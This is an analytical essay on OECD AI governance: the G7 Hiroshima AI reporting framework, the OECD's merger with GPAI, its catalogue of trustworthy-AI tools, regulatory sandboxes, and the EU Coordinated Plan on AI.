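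The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* names thirteen companies that had by then pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the organisations whose reports it published in April. The list has 20 entries but 19 organisations, because Rakuten appears twice. It includes all the pledging companies except Amazon, and seven others, among them the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, the Canadian telecoms company Telus and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

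Organisations can report at any time, which explains most of the differences between the OECD's later figures. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and the OECD had published 25 by the end of the year. Amazon kept its pledge. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a 23-page report from the company among the 2025 submissions, along with reports from Hitachi and the Japanese firm ABEJA. On its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD now says that the 2025 paper's analysis covered all 25 submissions, but the paper's abstract gives 20.

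### The September 2025 post

Plonk and Perset summarised the paper in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Their ten findings include several differences between organisations. Larger technology firms focused more on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public cannot see. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools. Several also found that writing the report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

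Plonk and Perset oppose ranking the reports. They write that participants "strongly object to the idea" because rankings could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. The concern about honesty is sound, because a company that loses marks for admitting that a safeguard failed will stop admitting such things, and in a voluntary scheme it can also leave. But the "broad agreement" against ranking that they cite comes from the organisations that would be ranked. Their argument also doesn't rule out publishing which questions each organisation answered and whether it gave evidence. Companies already compete over reporting, as the title of Salesforce's 2026 contribution to the blog shows: the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

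The post is least convincing in its conclusion, where the authors write that "transparency is becoming a norm, not an exception". Perset and Fialho Esposito had described their results as "preliminary insights" from 20 organisations, a caveat that the post repeats near the start but leaves out of its conclusion. These organisations chose to take part, and most of the April group had pledged in advance, so they are probably more open than the industry as a whole. One round of reports also cannot show a trend. The authors also write that the reports show organisations "adopting layered risk management", when they only show that organisations say they are. The OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report and warns that being listed does not certify compliance with the code.

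The next year's figures modestly support the claim. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026, up from 25 in the whole of 2025. More than 50 had pledged to report. The published list of pledges includes newcomers such as Mistral AI and Cohere but not Anthropic, Google or NTT, all of which had reported the year before. These three could still report without a pledge. But if disclosure were already a norm, the best-known participants would presumably be the easiest to sign up again.

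### What changed in version 2.0

Plonk and Perset ended with proposals for improving the scheme, many of them from participants. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and its announcement shows which proposals it adopted (OECD, 2026).

| Proposal | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Simpler forms with structured answers | Adopted, with tick-boxes beside the written answers |
| Separate tracks for developers, deployers and research bodies | Adopted for model developers, application developers and deployers, with no track announced for research bodies |
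| Regular updates for new technology | Questions on AI agents added |
| A shared glossary | Not among the announced changes |
| An official logo for participants | Not among the announced changes |

The tick-boxes have already made it possible to count how many organisations follow a practice. In 2025, working from the first round's prose answers, Plonk and Perset could only write that "many" or "most" organisations did something. *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 OECD post by two of their colleagues, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can access.

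The lack of a glossary matters more than the lack of a logo, because two companies that tick the same box may mean different things by it, and a tick is harder to question than a written answer. A logo might attract more participants, but customers could easily mistake it for the certification the OECD says it does not provide.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

The main objection to the scheme is that reporting is voluntary and nobody can check what companies write. Better forms do not solve either problem. Plonk and Perset reply that voluntary openness complements regulation. They concede that "comparability across reports is sometimes limited", but value the scheme as a way for organisations to learn from one another.

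The scheme would complement laws such as those in California and New York. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. HAIP reports have no such deadline, and there is no penalty for not reporting. They describe how an organisation handles incidents in general, and the organisation has no duty to disclose a particular one.

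The reply is strongest for organisations and subjects that these laws leave out. A small firm or a Japanese telecoms company can report under HAIP, and the questionnaire covers watermarks and research as well as safety. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* makes a similar case for using HAIP alongside the EU's AI Act. For the largest American developers, however, the state laws now cover the disclosures that matter most for safety, and a company that no such law covers can still choose to disclose nothing. Legal deadlines cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed, but they should give regulators cases that never reach the press. The OECD already plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM.

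## The merger with GPAI, trustworthy AI tools and regulatory sandboxes

The OECD's definitions and reporting forms will spread widely only if non-member governments adopt them too. In July 2024 the OECD merged its work on AI with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which gave a say in that work to six GPAI members outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

### What GPAI was and why it merged

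GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The Brookings commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) recounts that the United States stayed out at first and joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. GPAI started that year with 15 members and had 29 by 2024. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw its experts, who studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

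Brookings praises the growth in membership but criticises GPAI's structure, funding and mission. Because the two centres ran all the substantive work, other members felt Canada and France were in control. Contributions were minimal or voluntary, so funding was uncertain and staff turnover was high. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European governments wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to officials. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that governments could use.

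The merger also had a more immediate cause. According to the founding concept note (GPAI, 2024), the OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. Members extended the agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group then offered them a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a joint partnership with it, and GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024. The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval.

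According to the note, the merger was meant to combine complementary work, let more countries and experts take part, and reduce costs and duplication. Members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget would owe €20,000 a year, compared with the €54,000 that members had been contributing to GPAI's secretariat.

### What the partnership changed

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
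| Council | Ministers from all members | Sets the broad direction, normally once a year |
| Plenary | All members, with business, civil society, unions and expert centres as observers | Decides by consensus on the work programme, publications and new members |
| Steering Group | Some members, the expert centres and outside groups | Prepares the Plenary's decisions but takes none itself |
| Expert community | GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network | Advises governments and works on projects |
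| Secretariat | OECD staff | Drafts papers and organises the work |

On paper, this answers much of the criticism. The centres in Montreal, Paris and now Tokyo have a seat on the Steering Group but only observe in the Plenary, and the common programme has a regular budget. Funding for practical projects is less secure. National governments still pay for the centres, and experts who want to work outside the agreed programme must find the money elsewhere. Brookings predicted that the merger would fix all three problems, but it did so in September 2024, before the partnership's first Council meeting.

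"Equal footing" needs a similar qualification. GPAI defines it as making no distinction between members in its discussions and decisions, and planned to open Secretariat jobs to nationals of every member. But the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. New members must adhere to the Recommendation on AI, which only the OECD's Council can amend. Brazil therefore has the same vote as France on a GPAI report, but no seat on the Council.

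Perset and Aranda do not mention the failed hosting talks, or that GPAI had considered leaving the OECD, in their January 2025 review of the year, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. They call the partnership the team's "most significant milestone" and say that it brings together 44 countries "on equal footing", a step towards "a more unified approach" to AI policy worldwide. The review consists mostly of activity figures, including 47 blog posts and 1.7 million visitors to the website. It also dates the new definition of an AI system to May 2024, six months too late.

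The partnership has since grown to 46 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, a summary of a February 2026 speech. Later events give less support to the claim about a more unified approach. In July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a forum for global governance. The signatories included Brazil and Serbia, and Serbia had hosted GPAI's first Council meeting after the merger. Some governments evidently see GPAI membership as one option among several.

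### The Tokyo workshop

Yuko Harayama and Perset gave a fuller account of the merger in June 2025, in the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*. They write that the OECD brings "policy strength" and GPAI an "experimental, applied focus". This comes close to the old argument about GPAI's mission, but they present it as settled, describing the two bodies as having been "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated". According to Brookings, experts and governments disagreed about GPAI's purpose for years. Neither this post nor the January review discusses the earlier complaints about funding or about two countries' control over the work.

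The workshop itself brought more than 170 people to Tokyo on 28 and 29 May. They worked in four groups:

- The group on the "Global South" looked at how developing countries could build their own AI capacity.
- The open-source group discussed shared repositories, responsible licences and safe governance.
- The interoperability group proposed comparing countries' governance tools, running regulatory sandboxes across borders and agreeing on measures of alignment.
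- The group on languages and cultures wanted representative datasets for languages that major models serve poorly.

Harayama and Perset call the event "a new model of agile global governance", which is too grand for a workshop that could only suggest projects. They also say too little about the significance of its official label, "GPAI-Associated". Under the concept note, an associated project is outside the partnership's own programme and budget, and members get three weeks to comment on it. Harayama heads the Tokyo centre that organised the event, so she was describing her own work. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) records that the centre presented the results in Paris two weeks later and received high praise, but this is also the organiser's account.

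One idea on the post's list, the workshop's call for further work on an AI policy toolkit for developing countries, has progressed. By June 2026 the OECD was promoting an AI Policy Toolkit with guidance and examples for governments. Work on the toolkit had begun before the Tokyo workshop, so this progress can be credited only partly to the workshop.

### A catalogue of tools

The OECD opened its Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI in March 2023, before the merger. By the end of that year, the catalogue held 700 tools and more than 100 metrics, according to the OECD's *2023*.

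The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "tool" to mean "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy" and sorts tools into technical, procedural and educational ones. For example, software that tests a hiring system for bias is technical, a risk-management guideline is procedural, and a staff training course is educational. Metrics are formulas for measuring properties such as fairness or robustness.

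Anyone can submit an entry, including the company that makes the tool. The OECD also gathers software automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It selects projects by how often users have copied or starred them, and ChatGPT fills in details such as the intended users before a further review. The page gives the cut-off as the top 10% of projects in one place and the top 1% in another. Both cut-offs measure popularity, so a bias test that meets them can still miss bias.

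The page also seems to contradict itself on quality control. It says the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but the disclaimer at the bottom says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Most likely, staff check each tool's description but don't test whether the tool works. An earlier OECD post, *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, was clearer. It introduced the framework behind the catalogue and explained that the framework was meant to help people find a suitable type of tool, not to assess the quality of individual tools.

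Listing tools in the catalogue makes them easier to find, but it does not solve the other problem the OECD set out to address, which is that it is hard to know "which ones are the most effective". Users can help by submitting accounts of their experience with a tool, though those who choose to do so may have a stake in the result.

Plonk, Rendtorff-Smith and Perset left this limit out when they promoted the catalogue in February 2026. Their post, *Turning AI ambition into action*, previewed the OECD's events at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. One was a panel on open-source tools, where the OECD would present the catalogue and call for more entries. Partners included Mozilla, the UK AI Security Institute and the French developer Mistral AI. The three authors write that the OECD and GPAI were turning years of analysis into tools for policymakers that would "have real impact".

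In an earlier version of the post, the OECD went further, noting that many governments were asking how to "build, procure, evaluate and oversee AI in practice" and presenting the catalogue as one of the tools "designed to help answer these questions". The catalogue can help a ministry draw up a list of products to consider. But a ministry that bought one because it appeared on an OECD website would be relying on a check that the OECD says it has not made. The requested new entries, especially those from regions with few so far, would make the catalogue more representative but would not solve this problem.

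### How a regulatory sandbox works

Regulatory sandboxes provide a supervised test of a particular product, which the catalogue does not. In the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* (March 2026), Perset and her OECD colleague Anna Pietikäinen define a sandbox as a scheme that generally offers "temporary regulatory flexibility or waivers" so that firms can test a product under controlled conditions, though no definition is universally accepted.

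The details vary, but a typical sandbox runs as follows:

1. The regulator sets the objectives, timetable and criteria for entry and exit, as CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy, recommends.
2. Firms apply and explain why they are suitable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, regulators may look for a sufficiently mature product, a field of public interest and a willingness to share lessons. Some give priority to start-ups and smaller firms.
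3. The regulator chooses the participants, agrees on safeguards and may suspend particular legal requirements for them.
4. The firms test their products for a limited time while the regulator watches for harm and for rules that work badly.
5. The regulator closes the trial, evaluates it and uses the results to improve its guidance or propose changes to the law.

Suppose a lender wants to test an AI system that scores loan applicants. The regulator might let the lender try it on a limited number of real applicants if staff review every refusal and compare the results for men and women. If the system treats one group unfairly, the lender can correct it before thousands of people lose access to credit.

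For the last step, Perset and Pietikäinen want regulators to report results and feed them back into policy, but they do not explain what happens to a product that depended on a waiver once the waiver ends. The firm may have to change or withdraw the product unless the regulator changes the rule. Natalie Cohen, an OECD official whom they thank for her contribution, had stressed the need for exit strategies in a discussion that Digital Watch's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries* summarises.

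### What countries have tried

The post draws on a webinar in November 2025 that Perset and Pietikäinen moderated, with speakers from seven countries.

| Country | Approach |
|---|---|
| Spain | Turned the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into practical steps, then published guidance in December 2025 |
| Luxembourg | Brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies to deal with overlapping duties |
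| Thailand | Starts with uses that current rules allow, then sandboxes for sectors such as banking, and later wider ones that include government |
| Singapore | Pairs firms that use generative AI with specialist testers |
| Brazil | Has a university train participants before they experiment and evaluate the results |
| Israel | Funds regulators that start sandboxes and gives grants to firms that join |
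| South Korea | Has long experience, but finds it hard to turn results into better rules |

The practical advice drawn from these cases is that regulators should use sandboxes where a product is promising, the risks are substantial and there is something to learn about the rules. Sandboxes are less useful where risks are low or the law is already clear. A single AI product can fall under privacy, safety and consumer law, so the authorities involved need to coordinate from the start. They should also recruit a mix of large and small firms, because lessons from one kind of participant may not apply to others.

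The most persuasive example comes from Singapore. In its pilot, 17 organisations from nine countries worked with 16 specialist testers, who found that a chatbot that handled English safely leaked confidential information when asked in Mandarin, a fault that an English-only test would have missed. This supports good testing more than relaxing the law, since the pilot as described involved expert evaluation and no waiver. Spain's example, too, mainly concerns help with compliance.

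The 2026 post uses "sandbox" more broadly than the OECD paper it builds on, *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023). In the paper, participating firms obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes. The post adds "operational" sandboxes, which provide data and computing facilities for tests, and hybrids of the two. This broader usage reflects what governments now do, but it makes success harder to judge, because a scheme that suspends consumer protections carries risks that a shared computing facility does not. The post's figure of more than 60 sandboxes has the same problem, since it combines "AI, data, and technology" sandboxes.

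### Do sandboxes work?

According to the post, sandboxes help find risks early, teach regulators about new technology, speed up market entry and attract investment. The clearest evidence is for investment. The 2023 paper, whose drafting was led by Muñoz Ferrandis, Perset and Yokomori, points to higher venture capital investment in financial technology start-ups. But regulators pick participants that look promising, so some of those firms might have raised more money anyway. Investment is also weak evidence of whether products became safer.

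Outside organisations mostly confirm that sandboxes are demanding to run. *Sandboxes*, by the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that took part in the webinar, describes them as complex to set up, resource-intensive and dependent on skilled regulators. It still favours them, as does CIPL, which wants them to be a "cornerstone" of regulation that supports innovation. Both organisations promote sandboxes, and their views on how to run one are informed, but they are weaker evidence on whether one reduces harm. Showing that would require comparing firms that used a sandbox with similar firms that tested their products without one.

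Perset and Pietikäinen acknowledge many of the problems. Regulators may lack the expertise to supervise complex systems. Strict safeguards can drive away small firms, as South Korea found, while loose ones expose the public to harm. Firms may go "jurisdiction hopping" in search of the most permissive country. Exempting some companies but not their competitors can conflict with equal treatment under the law. Perset and Pietikäinen also admit that impact is difficult to measure and that sandboxes without clear metrics may remain "isolated experiments".

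These admissions undercut the title's promise of public trust. The post cites no evidence that people trust an AI product more because it went through a sandbox, and it leaves open what role civil society should play. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), the source of the post's count, treats transparency and inclusion as critical to success. A sandbox whose members, waivers and results stay secret could reasonably make people more suspicious. Sandboxes are much easier to justify as a way for regulators to learn, provided the regulators publish what they find.

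The post ends by proposing that the OECD, which it describes as "well placed" for the task, develop comparable ways of measuring results. Common measures would fill a gap and give the organisation a continuing role in schemes that national regulators run.

### The EU's plan and the OECD's agenda

The OECD already has such a role in the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, under which the European Commission and member states align their policies and investment. The EU adopted the plan in 2018 and revised it in 2021, aiming to mobilise at least €20 billion a year by 2030. Gosia Nikowska and Perset wrote about it in November 2025, in a post accompanying the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The report draws on a survey and interviews with policymakers in 2024.

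The post and the European Commission's announcement of the findings, *New OECD-EC Report*, open with the same sentence, which calls the plan a "shared vision". By then, 24 of the 27 member states had national AI strategies, but fewer than half had set aside a budget for them. Most paid for AI through wider digital programmes, which makes it hard to tell how much they spend or whether the EU is near its target. Fifteen had national data strategies, and about two-thirds helped firms adopt AI. More than half had set up AI centres, but these seldom worked together across borders. The data mainly show how little cross-border collaboration there was, although the Commission concludes that they show "the value of collaboration".

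OECD (2025) credits Nikowska, who heads a unit in the Commission's AI Office, with contributing to the report, and Perset with strategic direction and editing. The Commission paid for the study and the OECD carried it out, so the post presents it on behalf of both bodies. Several of the figures are nevertheless unflattering to EU governments.

The arrangement shows how national policy and the OECD's agenda influence each other. Governments told the OECD what they were doing, and its staff sorted the answers into common categories such as data, computing power and skills. The OECD then asked its own working party and a group under the EU's AI Board to comment on the draft. The report found that countries monitored their strategies unevenly and called for common EU indicators. According to the European Commission (2026), by May 2026 the AI Board was using the findings as a baseline for updating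 national plans, and the Commission intended to use the OECD's method of estimating AI investment in a new observatory. A government may end up reporting its spending in the OECD's categories even if it ignores the OECD's voluntary Principles.
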